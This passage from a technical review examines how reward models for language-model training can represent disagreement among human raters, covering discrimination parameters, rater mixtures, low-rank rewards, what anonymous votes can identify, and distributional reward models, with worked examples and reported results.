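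The second ambiguity is that flipping the sign of all the scores and discriminations also leaves the predictions unchanged, just as swapping every label does in Dawid-Skene. One way to choose the sign is to assume that most raters are not perverse, as Whitehill and colleagues do with a prior centred on an ability of 1.

The starting scores can also determine whether the learned scores come out the right way round or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues trained a shared reward function and a discrimination for each of four simulated raters, three of whom voted in line with the true reward and one against it. When all scores started at zero, the learned scores came out the right way round in all 200 runs, but with large random starting scores they did so in only 36%. When three of the four raters voted against the true reward, starting from zero always produced reversed scores.

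#### Unanimous panels

Unanimous votes cause a further problem. If all three raters vote for A and have positive discriminations, the estimated score difference is infinite, as it is when a model fits a single majority label in isolation. Unanimous panels are common. When 70% of people prefer A, all three raters vote for A 34% of the time.

A prior on the score difference makes the estimate finite. For three raters with a discrimination of 1, a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a difference of 0.88, or 71% support for A. A standard deviation of 2 gives 1.76, or 85%. The votes are the same in both cases, so the gap comes entirely from the developer's assumption about how far apart answers usually are.

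A rater who never votes against the fitted scores can likewise get an infinite discrimination estimate. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) restricts each rater's discrimination to between 0.5 and 2 and penalises departures from 1.

#### Sharing information through a reward model

A reward model reduces the need for a prior on each pair, because the same parameters produce all the scores. Developers can put the rater parameters directly into its loss, which without a position bias becomes

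loss = −log σ(a_j × (r_chosen − r_rejected))

Training then adjusts the scores and the discriminations together. If a unanimous panel prefers a short answer but panels on similar pairs are divided, the divided votes limit how large the score difference can become. The model in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019) similarly shares information by assuming that items with similar features have similar scores, and it can also score items that nobody has judged.

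Shared parameters also connect raters who never judge the same pair, because votes on one rater's comparisons change the scores on another's. Hosseini and colleagues call this an optimisation mechanism and don't claim it makes the model identifiable. The earlier problem returns if a reward model is flexible enough to score code and poems on separate scales.

After training, developers usually keep the scores and discard the rater parameters. The reward model then predicts the probability that a rater with a discrimination of 1 and no bias would choose each response, which can differ from the vote share. In the example where a weak rater dissented, it would predict 78% support for A, while the average probability across the three actual raters is 74%. To get calibrated vote shares, developers have to average over the raters.

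### Tests on real votes

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. Such sites often use Elo ratings, which come from chess and change after every contest, so the order of the records affects the ranking. *am-ELO* instead fits all the votes at once and gives each rater a discrimination parameter. It uses 4,321 votes on 20 AI models from the 42 people who had voted at least 50 times.

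Adding discriminations reduced the mean squared error of the predictions from 0.1234 to 0.1208. The chance that a randomly chosen win received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen loss rose from 75.0% to 75.8%. Both gains are about as large as the paper's reported margins of variation, so accounting for rater differences improved the predictions little on this dataset.

The discriminations are also hard to interpret. am-ELO gives each AI model one score, so the score difference between two models is the same for every prompt. But people on the site write their own prompts, and someone who asks simple questions that both models answer well will vote almost evenly and get a low discrimination, however carefully they read. am-ELO can't separate close comparisons from unreliable raters because it doesn't measure how close the individual answers were.

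Liu and colleagues also altered the votes of up to half the raters. With am-ELO, the rankings before and after the change were about 30% as inconsistent as with the other methods. am-ELO also detected the altered raters with an F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, of about 90%. This score may overstate how well it detects people who guess. In the condition labelled "random", every win for one AI model became either a tie or a win for the other. The simulated raters therefore tended to contradict the original votes, which makes them easier to detect than real guessers.

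Shejole and colleagues estimate scores and discriminations with their own version of the EM algorithm. Its central step updates each worker's discrimination by comparing the scores of the items the worker chose and rejected:

discrimination = (sum of g) / (2 × sum of κ × g²)

Here g is the chosen item's current score minus the rejected item's, and κ is a weight between 0 and ¼ that the algorithm calculates for each vote. If a worker guesses, positive and negative values of g cancel out and the worker's discrimination is near 0. The algorithm then uses the new discriminations to update the scores and repeats both steps.

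They tested the method on two tasks with known answers. In one, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements about which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 workers made 11,763 judgements about which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows how often each method put two items in the right order.

| Method | What varies between raters | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bradley-Terry | Nothing | 79.0% | 68.0% |
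| Crowd-BT | Chance of a reversed vote | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| Shejole and colleagues | Discrimination | 79.2% | 69.6% |

Modelling the workers gained 0.2 points on faces and up to 2 points on passages. One likely reason for the difference is that the creators of the face dataset had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age gap. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers until they made up 44% of the workers, the ranking from the plain Bradley-Terry model became much worse, while the rankings from methods with discriminations worsened least. Rater parameters are therefore most useful when nobody has screened the raters. The method gives each item its own score. RLHF requires models that predict scores from an item's features, which the paper leaves to future work.

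Lamparth and colleagues come closest to testing the full formula on expert preferences. Eight psychiatric clinicians rated five answers to each of 57 questions about triage and documentation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Lamparth and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons and estimated a discrimination and a bias for each clinician. The answer that the question's author had marked as best was always among the top three when the model included these parameters, but came last at least once with plain Bradley-Terry scores. A single question could explain this difference, and they acknowledge that the measure isn't ideal.

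They say the bias can capture how readily a clinician breaks ties, but tied ratings produced no comparisons, so the data contain little direct evidence about tie-breaking. The bias also doesn't measure a preference for a position on the screen, because the answers appeared in random order.

### Negative and near-zero discrimination

A rater with a negative discrimination tends to vote for the lower-scoring answer, perhaps because they misread the instructions or confused the buttons. As in Dawid-Skene, a vote for B from such a rater counts as evidence for A.

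The same calculation is harmful when the rater wants something else. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer short answers and 30% always prefer long ones. The simpler Bradley-Terry model is better for these raters. It gives short answers an advantage of 0.85, which would be larger without the minority's votes. A model that allows negative discriminations can explain every vote by giving the minority negative values. Each of their votes for a long answer then counts as evidence for short ones, and without a prior or limits on the parameters, the predicted certainty of the majority's choice rises towards 100%. If the developer forbids negative values, the minority's discriminations fall to zero and their votes have no effect.

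A discrimination near zero is just as ambiguous. It shows that a rater's votes are unrelated to the fitted scores, and Xu and colleagues stress that discrimination measures agreement with the learned ranking, not correctness. Suppose the scores mostly reflect accuracy, and one rater always chooses the shorter answer. If the shorter answer is more accurate in half the comparisons, this rater agrees with the scores half the time and gets a discrimination of about zero, as would a rater who flips a coin.

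A rater who shares the majority's taste on some topics and has the opposite taste on others can also get a low discrimination estimate. In a simulation by Hosseini and colleagues, one rater voted against the true reward on a random quarter or half of occasions and in line with it otherwise, and the estimated discrimination was near zero or slightly positive. That rater switched sides at random, but one who switched by topic would produce the same average. *Who can we trust?* (2026) allows for part of this variation among AI judges by testing a version of the model that gives each judge a separate discrimination for every quality it assesses.

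Discrimination can therefore be a poor basis for excluding or paying raters. Liu and colleagues suggest that platforms could drop raters with low discrimination and pay the rest in proportion to their discrimination. This would remove some careless raters but also reward people for agreeing with the overall ranking.

Repeating comparisons can help tell consistent dissenters from raters who guess, because only the guessers will reverse their answers half the time. The other remedy is to change the model. Simpson and Gurevych criticise Crowd-BT and similar methods for treating personal preferences as labelling errors. Their model gives each person a separate set of scores, which combines a shared consensus with that person's departures from it. A rater can therefore disagree consistently without being counted as unreliable.

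## Can vote data reveal groups of raters who want different things?

Models that assume one true label per comparison can discard a minority's votes even on comparisons where the minority is as accurate as everyone else. Suppose raters decide half of all comparisons by quality, and each rater picks the better answer 95% of the time. They decide the other half by style, with 70% of raters always preferring the short answer and 30% always preferring the long one.

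A Dawid-Skene model, which estimates true labels and raters' error rates together, assigns a single true label to each style pair. If these labels match the larger group's preferences, that group's members appear to be right on 97.5% of all comparisons, the average of 95% and 100%. Members of the minority appear to be right on 47.5%, the average of 95% and 0%, which is slightly worse than guessing.

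A vote from the larger group then gets a weight of ln(0.975 / 0.025), or 3.66, and a vote from the minority gets −0.10. On quality pairs, the correct weight for both is 2.94. If two minority raters choose the better answer and one majority rater mistakenly chooses the other, the model gives the mistaken answer a probability of 98%, whereas the correct weights would give it 5%. If all three members of a panel belong to the minority and all choose A, the model gives B the higher probability.

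An accuracy of 47.5% could belong to a minority rater or to someone who flips a coin, and so could a near-zero discrimination in an item-response model. Agreement between pairs of raters distinguishes the two. Two minority raters agree on 95% of all comparisons, while two coin flippers agree on 50%.

### Rater mixture models

A rater mixture model uses this pattern. It gives each group its own scores and treats each rater's group as unknown. Let η_k be the share of raters in group k. Within a group, votes follow the Bradley-Terry model with that group's scores, so the probability of everything a rater did is a product over the rater's comparisons:

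P(rater's votes | group k) = product of σ(r_k,chosen − r_k,rejected)

The EM algorithm can fit the model, this time with raters as the things to classify. The E-step calculates the probability that rater i belongs to group k:

γ_ik = η_k × P(i's votes | group k) / [sum of the same expression over all groups]

The M-step sets η_k to the average of γ_ik over all raters and retrains each group k's scores on everyone's votes, weighting rater i's votes by γ_ik.

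For example, suppose the current estimate is that 70% of raters belong to a group that picks the short answer 80% of the time, and 30% to a group that picks the long one 80% of the time. A rater who has cast one vote, for a long answer, has a 63% probability of belonging to the second group. After three votes for long answers and one for a short answer, the probability is 87%. After eight for long answers and two for short ones, it is 99.9%. Votes on quality pairs don't affect these figures, because both groups are equally likely to cast them.

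The minority's quality votes now count in full towards the minority's scores. But if the groups' models share no parameters, each model has to learn what quality is from its own group's votes alone, which is harder for a small group because it has fewer votes.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies this method to language models without training a separate reward model. Its algorithm, EM-DPO, trains one copy of a language model per group. An answer's score for a group is the logarithm of its probability under that group's copy divided by its probability under the starting model. The E-step uses these scores to assign raters to groups, and the M-step trains each copy on the weighted votes.

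A test of EM-DPO used 1,500 simulated raters, who each answered 32 opinion-poll questions with probabilities taken from real polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. The algorithm wasn't given the raters' countries. Accuracy on held-out choices was then measured for each country, using the copy of the model that suited it best. Compared with a single model, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 71.0% for Britain, the smallest group, but fell from 73.2% to 71.5% for Indonesia.

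Accuracy, weighted by each country's share of raters, was 73.9% with a single model and 74.2% with EM-DPO. Training a separate model for each known country gave only 74.8%, so finding the groups could improve accuracy little on this dataset. EM-DPO also had an advantage over the single model because the best of its several copies was chosen on the evaluation data, which can raise the result by chance. However, EM-DPO separated chosen from rejected answers by a wider margin than the single model in all four countries.

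Developers also have to choose the number of groups. Chidambaram and colleagues chose four groups for both datasets because the margins peaked there or rose little afterwards. One dataset had only three simulated personalities, so the number of groups that predicts well isn't necessarily the number that exists. They acknowledge that the EM algorithm is sensitive to its starting point and that real preferences probably lie on a continuum.

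### Low-rank reward models

Someone may care a lot about accuracy, a little about brevity and not at all about tone, and so fit no group exactly. A low-rank reward model allows for this by giving everyone the same small set of basis rewards but letting each rater combine them differently:

rater i's score = w_i1 × R_1 + w_i2 × R_2 + … + w_iK × R_K

R_1 to R_K are the basis rewards, and the w's are rater i's weights on them. Each basis reward scores every answer. The model is "low-rank" because K is much smaller than the number of raters. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) treats the basis rewards as criteria that people use to express their preferences.

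In the opening example, two basis rewards are enough, one for quality and one for brevity. The majority weights them 1 and 1, and the minority weights them 1 and −1. Both groups' votes on quality pairs train the same quality reward, so the model learns about quality from the minority without adopting its preference for length.

The other models are special cases of this one. If every rater has a weight of 1 on one basis reward and 0 on the rest, the model is a rater mixture. If there is only one basis reward, a rater's weight is the discrimination parameter from an item-response model.

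*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing reward model and replaces its single output with K outputs. It then learns the basis rewards and every rater's weights together by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. For a new rater, it keeps the basis fixed and estimates only the K weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) finds starting values by arranging the votes in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair, then factorising the table. Freedman (2026) reports in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that earlier work found ten comparisons can be enough to infer a new rater's weights.

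Bose and colleagues require each rater's weights on the basis rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, so with only one basis reward, all raters have the same preferences. Freedman allows negative weights, so one person can penalise what another rewards. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, compared the two choices on simulated raters with opposing tastes. With one basis reward, the non-negative version was right on 50.9% of held-out pairs and the signed version on 89.0%. With two, the non-negative version reached 88.8%, because it could use one reward for a taste and the other for its opposite.

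When weights can be negative, vote data don't determine a unique set of basis rewards. A basis of "quality plus brevity" and "quality minus brevity" can produce the same scores for every rater as a basis of "quality" and "brevity". Developers can therefore interpret a rater's complete reward, but an individual basis reward may not represent a real human value.

### What anonymous votes leave open

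All these models need to know which votes came from the same person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how little the votes on a comparison reveal without that link. They code a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as −1, and describe each comparison with three quantities:

- The average preference, μ, is the mean vote. A 70–30 split gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
- Stable disagreement, τ, is the variance between raters' own long-run averages. It is 0 if all raters would split their votes in the same proportions when asked repeatedly.
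- The non-binary share, α, is how often raters have no strict preference, for example because they find the answers tied or impossible to compare. If the form forces them to choose, the model assumes that they flip a fair coin.

Unlimited anonymous votes determine μ exactly, but they restrict the other two only to a range:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Saravanan and colleagues give three extreme explanations of a 50–50 vote, which differ in stable disagreement (τ) and the non-binary share (α). Every rater may waver between two real preferences (τ = 0, α = 0). Half may always prefer A and half always B (τ = 1, α = 0). Or nobody may have a preference, and everyone may be guessing because the form requires a choice (τ = 0, α = 1). For a 70–30 split, τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84 and α anywhere from 0 to 0.6.

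A developer might want to average out the noise in the first case, offer different answers to different people in the second, and ask a better question in the third. Anonymous votes have the same distribution in all three cases, so the developer can't reliably choose between these responses by running a statistical test on the votes.

### Repeated votes and a tie option

Asking some raters the same question again reveals stable disagreement. The product of two votes is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so the probability that they differ is half of one minus the average product. For two different raters, the average product is μ². For two votes by the same rater it is μ² + τ, because raters with stable preferences repeat themselves. Subtracting one disagreement rate from the other gives

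disagreement between raters − disagreement within raters = τ / 2

Stable disagreement is therefore twice the gap. The table applies this to a 70–30 vote on the necklace pair, assuming raters choose a tie only when they have no preference.

| Explanation | Two raters differ | Same rater differs on a repeat | Stable disagreement | Ties, if allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every rater picks A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0 | 0% |
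| Everyone prefers A, but 30% of votes are errors | 42% | 42% | 0 | 0% |
| 70% always prefer A, 30% always prefer B | 42% | 0% | 0.84 | 0% |
| 40% always prefer A, 60% have no preference | 42% | 30% | 0.24 | 60% |

Repeats distinguish subgroups from wavering, but they can't distinguish wavering from random error, since the first two rows are identical. Only a tie option shows that nobody in the last row prefers B, even though stable disagreement there is above zero. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats alone don't determine the non-binary share and that ties alone don't determine stable disagreement, so measuring both takes both kinds of question.

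The formula assumes that a rater's two votes are related only through the rater's lasting preferences. A rater who remembers the first vote may repeat it to be consistent, and the formula would then overstate stable disagreement. A rater who always clicks the first answer will also appear to have a firm preference, unless the answers are shown in reverse order the second time.

Even a correct estimate doesn't show that people have different values. As Saravanan and colleagues stress, raters can also differ consistently because they interpret the task or the scoring rules differently. A rater who always misunderstands the instructions contributes to τ just as one with unusual taste does. They tested their results only on data simulated from their own model, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but can't show how real raters behave when asked the same question again.

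### Linking two votes by the same person

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) ask what a developer needs to know to train one language model for people with different preferences. They argue that the model should maximise the average reward across groups. In one of their examples, three equally large groups of readers disagree about how long a summary should be. The table shows each group's rewards.

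| Summary | Group that likes long | Group that likes short | Group that slightly prefers medium | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the medium summary wins 50.3% of votes against each of the others, so training on pooled votes ranks it first even though its average reward is the lowest. Two groups slightly prefer medium to short and the third strongly prefers short, but a vote records only which summary a rater chose, not how strongly they preferred it.

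Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous votes can't reliably reveal the ranking by average reward, whichever continuous curve links rewards to votes. This extends an earlier result by Siththaranjan and colleagues. Shirali and colleagues also prove that most practical learning methods can't use such votes to estimate how much the reward difference varies between groups. A developer would need that estimate to make even an approximate correction.

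Pairs of votes by the same person make this variance estimable. Let p be the probability that a particular rater prefers A. If the rater judged the comparison twice, the probability of two votes for A would be p². Averaged over raters, this gives the mean of p², and the vote share gives the mean of p. The variance of p is the first minus the square of the second:

variance of p = (mean of p²) − (mean of p)²

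This is exactly a quarter of Saravanan and colleagues' stable disagreement, because their coding runs from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

Saravanan and colleagues need some raters to judge the same comparison twice. Shirali and colleagues can instead use two different comparisons judged by the same person. They train a model to predict the joint probability of the two votes, then apply it to the case where the two comparisons are the same. This avoids the problem of raters remembering their first vote, but it relies on the model generalising correctly to a case that may be absent from its training data.

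To turn the variance of p into a variance of rewards, they treat the logistic curve as roughly straight. In the summary example, even with the correct average difference, their formula gives a variance of 1.8 for medium against short, but the true value is 3.6. This underestimate may help explain why their correction worked better in experiments when they made it stronger than the theory recommends.

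#### When every group votes on every pair

With one vote from each group on every comparison, a developer can recover the average reward exactly by keeping only unanimous panels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one group's representative picks A are the exponential of that group's score difference. The odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B are the product of these odds:

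P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(sum of the groups' score differences)

The differences in reward between the medium and short summaries (medium minus short) are 1, −3 and 1, which add up to −1. About 9% of panels are unanimous, and 73% of those choose the short summary, which also has the higher average reward.

Filtering for unanimous panels of randomly chosen raters doesn't have this effect. In the same example, 51% of unanimous random panels would choose the medium summary. The method works only because each group has exactly one representative.

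Discarding the divided panels also wastes most of the data. But Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, no loss of this general kind can reliably produce the best language model without discarding them. They suggest instead training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores.

Like item-response models, this approach infers how much people care from how consistently they vote. If the raters who like short summaries became careless, their estimated rewards would shrink and the average would shift towards the other groups' preferences, even though nobody's needs had changed.

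### Choosing among three answers

Chidambaram and colleagues change the question raters are asked instead of linking their votes. They begin with a population in which one half has exactly the opposite preferences to the other. Suppose one half scores short, medium and long answers 2, 0 and −2, while the other half scores them −2, 0 and 2. Every pair of answers then splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent, so collecting more votes on more pairs can't reveal the two groups.

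If each person instead picks a favourite from all three, the first group picks short 87% of the time, medium 12% and long 2%, and the second group does the reverse. Together they pick short 44% of the time, medium 12% and long 44%. Indifferent people would pick each answer a third of the time, so the medium answer's low share reveals the split.

A theorem from economics implies that one choice between answers per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences, if the number of people is unlimited. The theorem requires every person's reward to be a weighted sum of the same known features, with only the weights differing between people. The answers must vary enough in all these features, and extreme weights must be sufficiently rare. People's preferences must also be unrelated to the prompts and answers they see. This last condition may well fail on websites where visitors write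 their own prompts.

A simulation by Chidambaram and colleagues shows that identifiability does not guarantee accurate estimation. Each simulated rater had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made one choice. When raters chose between two options, EM-DPO predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of the opposed groups' choices correctly. With three options, it predicted 58.4% for both, while accuracy for the third group fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on plentiful data with known personalities reached 76.0%, 77.3% and 71.0%. A choice among three options carries more information than a choice between two, so some of the improvement might have come from having more data.

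### Why the results seem to conflict

Other work does recover groups from anonymous choices between two answers. In a toy example, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovers two raters' separate preferences without knowing who cast which vote. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, reports that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry groups is generically identifiable when people compare every pair of at least five items. This means the groups can be identified in all but a negligible part of possible cases. The equal and opposite groups are one of the exceptions.

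The result needs five answers partly because four give fewer vote shares than there are unknowns. Four answers form six pairs, each with one vote share, but two groups have seven unknowns: three score differences each and the size of one group. Five answers give ten vote shares for nine unknowns. Preference datasets often have just two answers per prompt, so they could meet this requirement only if a model connects the scores of answers to different prompts.

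The positive results assume that there are two groups and that each follows the Bradley-Terry curve. Under those assumptions, small departures from the expected curve can identify the groups. Saravanan and colleagues make neither assumption, so in their setting a vote share is compatible with many populations.

But ordinary mistakes can cause the same departures. If everyone has the same preferences and presses the wrong button 10% of the time, the Crowd-BT formula gives the probability of a vote for A as 0.9 × σ(d) + 0.1 × σ(−d). The same formula describes a population without button errors in which 10% of people have the opposite preferences. A mixture model fitted to anonymous votes could therefore indicate, with high confidence, a minority that doesn't exist. Linking each vote to its rater would separate the two explanations, because button errors are spread across all raters, while the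 same people hold the opposite preferences every time.

The table sets out what each kind of data can determine with unlimited raters.

| Data | Main assumptions | What they determine |
|---|---|---|
| One anonymous vote per rater | Raters without a preference guess evenly | Average preference on each comparison |
| The same | Two Bradley-Terry groups; all pairs among five or more answers | Both groups' scores and sizes, except in special cases |
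| One anonymous choice among three answers | Rewards are weighted sums of varied features; preferences unrelated to prompts | Distribution of preferences |
| Two votes by the same rater on one comparison | Votes independent given the rater's preferences | Stable disagreement |
| Two votes by the same rater on different comparisons | A model that generalises to repeated comparisons | Stable disagreement and, approximately, the variance of rewards |
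| Many varied votes by the same rater | Bradley-Terry votes; rewards are weighted sums of features | That rater's own reward |

### What rater identities add

The last row describes the richest kind of data. Chidambaram and colleagues show that varied comparisons can identify a rater's preferences from that rater's votes alone, but the number of comparisons has to grow with the number of features. The reward model that Eldagla and colleagues use has 4,096 features for each answer, many times the average number of votes per MultiPref rater. A rater mixture or low-rank model needs fewer votes from each rater because it learns the main differences between raters from everyone's votes, then estimates where each rater falls among them.

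In the opening example, rater identities would make the groups easy to see, because members of the same group agree on 95% of comparisons and members of different groups agree on 45%. Measuring this doesn't require anyone to judge the same pair twice. If raters judge different pairs, a model can still detect that someone repeatedly chooses shorter answers, but only if it represents length and the groups see similar prompts. If the groups see different prompts, a difference in taste could look like a difference between topics.

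Differences between raters have been harder to detect in real preference data. Eldagla and colleagues split each rater's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. They fitted this model to 200 raters from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each, and to 1,029 raters from PRISM, who had far fewer. On Community Alignment, the shared part raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 64% to 67%. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. On both datasets, a reward fitted to one rater predicted that rater's choices no better than a reward fitted to someone else.

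The personal parts didn't help for raters with over 200 comparisons either. For new raters, fitting the personal parts to five comparisons reduced accuracy by 1.2 points. Bose and colleagues had reported better results for their method, but Eldagla and colleagues say that a bug in the data preparation affected those figures. When Eldagla and colleagues tested the method on corrected data, it did worse than the original reward model.

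A method that couldn't find personal preferences would also produce these results, so Eldagla and colleagues tested the method on simulated raters with known tastes. In that test, a rater's own reward beat another rater's by 40 percentage points. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, which shows that PRISM has enough votes per person to reveal a strong preference.

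The method could still have missed weaker preferences. It also represents answers only by the internal numbers of a reward model that was trained to give each answer a single score for all raters. If that training removed features that raters value differently, personal weights could not restore them. The PRISM check can't rule this out, because Eldagla and colleagues inserted the artificial preference directly into those numbers.

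## Do trained models improve when disagreement is kept?

According to the theory of Cheng and colleagues, training on every vote works better than training on majority labels, provided the model of the raters is right. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on real preferences from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, they trained one reward model per dataset on majority labels and another on all the votes, with each vote as a separate training example. They tested the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

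The table shows the average probability that each Bradley-Terry model gave to the answer it preferred.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

The models trained on majority labels were more confident, as expected from score inflation. The MultiPref figures in the first row correspond to score differences of about 1.3 and 0.7.

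A model can be less confident overall without distinguishing the pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether a small score difference could identify contested pairs, on which some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller score difference than a randomly chosen uncontested one, where guessing gives 0.5.

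On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 at finding contested pairs, and the one trained on all votes scored 0.438. Each score has a standard error of about 0.04 if the usual 11% of test pairs are contested, so keeping all the votes made no detectable difference. Neither model could find the contested pairs, and neither could two larger reward models. Skywork, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.494, and NVIDIA's Nemotron, with 70 billion, scored 0.400.

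A likely reason is that a single score per answer cannot distinguish a tie from strong disagreement. The right score difference is zero both when everyone calls a pair a tie and when people split evenly into two groups with strong, opposite preferences. Contested answers also tend to differ visibly, for example in length or because one refuses the request, whereas tied answers may be nearly the same. A score that responds to such features will differ more between contested answers than between tied ones. The results of one model trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores fit this explanation, with an average score difference of 0.86 for tied pairs, 1.34 for strongly contested pairs and 1.57 for pairs with agreement.

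Training on all votes didn't make the models better at predicting individual votes either. On MultiPref, accuracy was 64.8% with all votes and 66.3% with majority labels. On HelpSteer2, it was 67.8% with all votes and 68.3% with majority labels. This doesn't refute the theory, because 500 test pairs are too few to detect a gain of a point or two.

### Predicting the spread of votes

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In the version that Zhang and colleagues propose, the score that a random rater would give answer A follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A. The model predicts both numbers from the text. The difference between a rater's scores for A and B is then also normal, with

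mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ accounts for raters giving similar scores to answers they find similar. During training, ρ is the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.

Fixed thresholds turn the difference into a vote. The rater declares a tie if the difference is between −0.5 and 0.5, slightly prefers A if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and significantly prefers A if it is above 1.5. The thresholds for preferring B are the same with a minus sign. The area under the normal curve in each region is the predicted share of that vote, and training brings the predicted shares as close as possible to the actual ones.

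The table shows two pairs that both have a mean difference of zero.

| Vote | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A significantly better | 0.1% | 31% |
| A slightly better | 16% | 13% |
| Tie | 68% | 13% |
| B slightly better | 16% | 13% |
| B significantly better | 0.1% | 31% |

Most raters call the first pair a tie, while the second divides them sharply.

The graded votes are essential for estimating the mean difference and the standard deviation separately. If raters record only a winner, a 70% share for A fits a mean difference of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 1 just as well as 1.57 with a standard deviation of 3. The thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5 fix the scale and so distinguish these cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier proposed a mean-variance model that uses only the winners, and Zhang and colleagues included it in their tests.

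| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded votes | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

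The mean-variance models flag contested pairs by comparing the difference in means with the two standard deviations, using a weight tuned on 500 other pairs. The model in the last row predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5 to an answer. It treats an answer as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. MultiPref has no separate scores for each answer, so this model works only on HelpSteer2.

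The mean-variance model with graded votes matched the accuracy of the Bradley-Terry models and was clearly better at finding contested pairs on MultiPref. Unlike those models, it also learned from ties and from the strength of each preference, so the improvement can't be attributed to modeling the variance alone.

An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest. If a developer used the model to flag the 11% of MultiPref pairs that looked most contested, about 19% of the flagged pairs would be contested, assuming the model's ratings of contested and uncontested pairs follow normal curves of equal width. For the score-distribution model on HelpSteer2, where 15% of pairs are contested, the same calculation gives about 27%. A developer could use such a model to decide which pairs to send to more raters, but removing every pair it flags would mostly remove uncontested ones.

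The predicted variance also doesn't show why raters disagree. The model's training data doesn't identify who cast each vote, so wavering raters and opposed subgroups can both increase the variance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could remove contested pairs or treat them differently during RLHF. Their experiments stop at the reward model, so they don't show whether either change would improve a language model.

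### Several reward models in place of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues keep the disagreement by training several reward models, each with a fixed weight. If 70% of people prefer the short necklace answer, the models that score it higher should have 70% of the total weight. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if the weights match the human vote share in this way on every pair of answers. A developer could then train a language model on each reward model and answer each request with one of these language models, drawn at random according to the weights.

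In theory, a small ensemble is enough to approximate the vote shares. Suppose k raters are chosen at random and each has a reward model that reproduces their preferences exactly. On a pair with vote share p, the share among the chosen raters has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one choice of raters must do as well as the average choice, so some ensemble of k models has a mean squared error of at most 1/(4k). For eight models, this bound is 1/32, which means a typical error of up to 18 percentage points.

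The proof doesn't provide a way to find such an ensemble, and finding a perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Halpern and colleagues therefore train the models one at a time. The first learns the vote shares, and each later model learns the error left by the earlier ones. The researchers adjust all the weights after adding each model.

They trained ensembles of eight models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM, a dataset whose votes come from ten reward models instead of people. Two to four models were enough to predict vote shares with a lower squared error than their benchmark for a single reward model, and the gains levelled off at about six.

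But the benchmark is easy to beat. It is an ideal model that always picks the majority's favourite, and it is scored as if it had predicted 100% support for that choice. When raters split 70–30 on a pair, its squared error is 0.3², or 0.09, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model could predict 70% and have no error.

Even a model that knows nothing can do better. If the majority's share of the votes is m, the benchmark's squared error is (1 − m)². Predicting 50% for every pair gives an error of (m − 0.5)², and subtracting one from the other gives

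(1 − m)² − (m − 0.5)² = 0.75 − m

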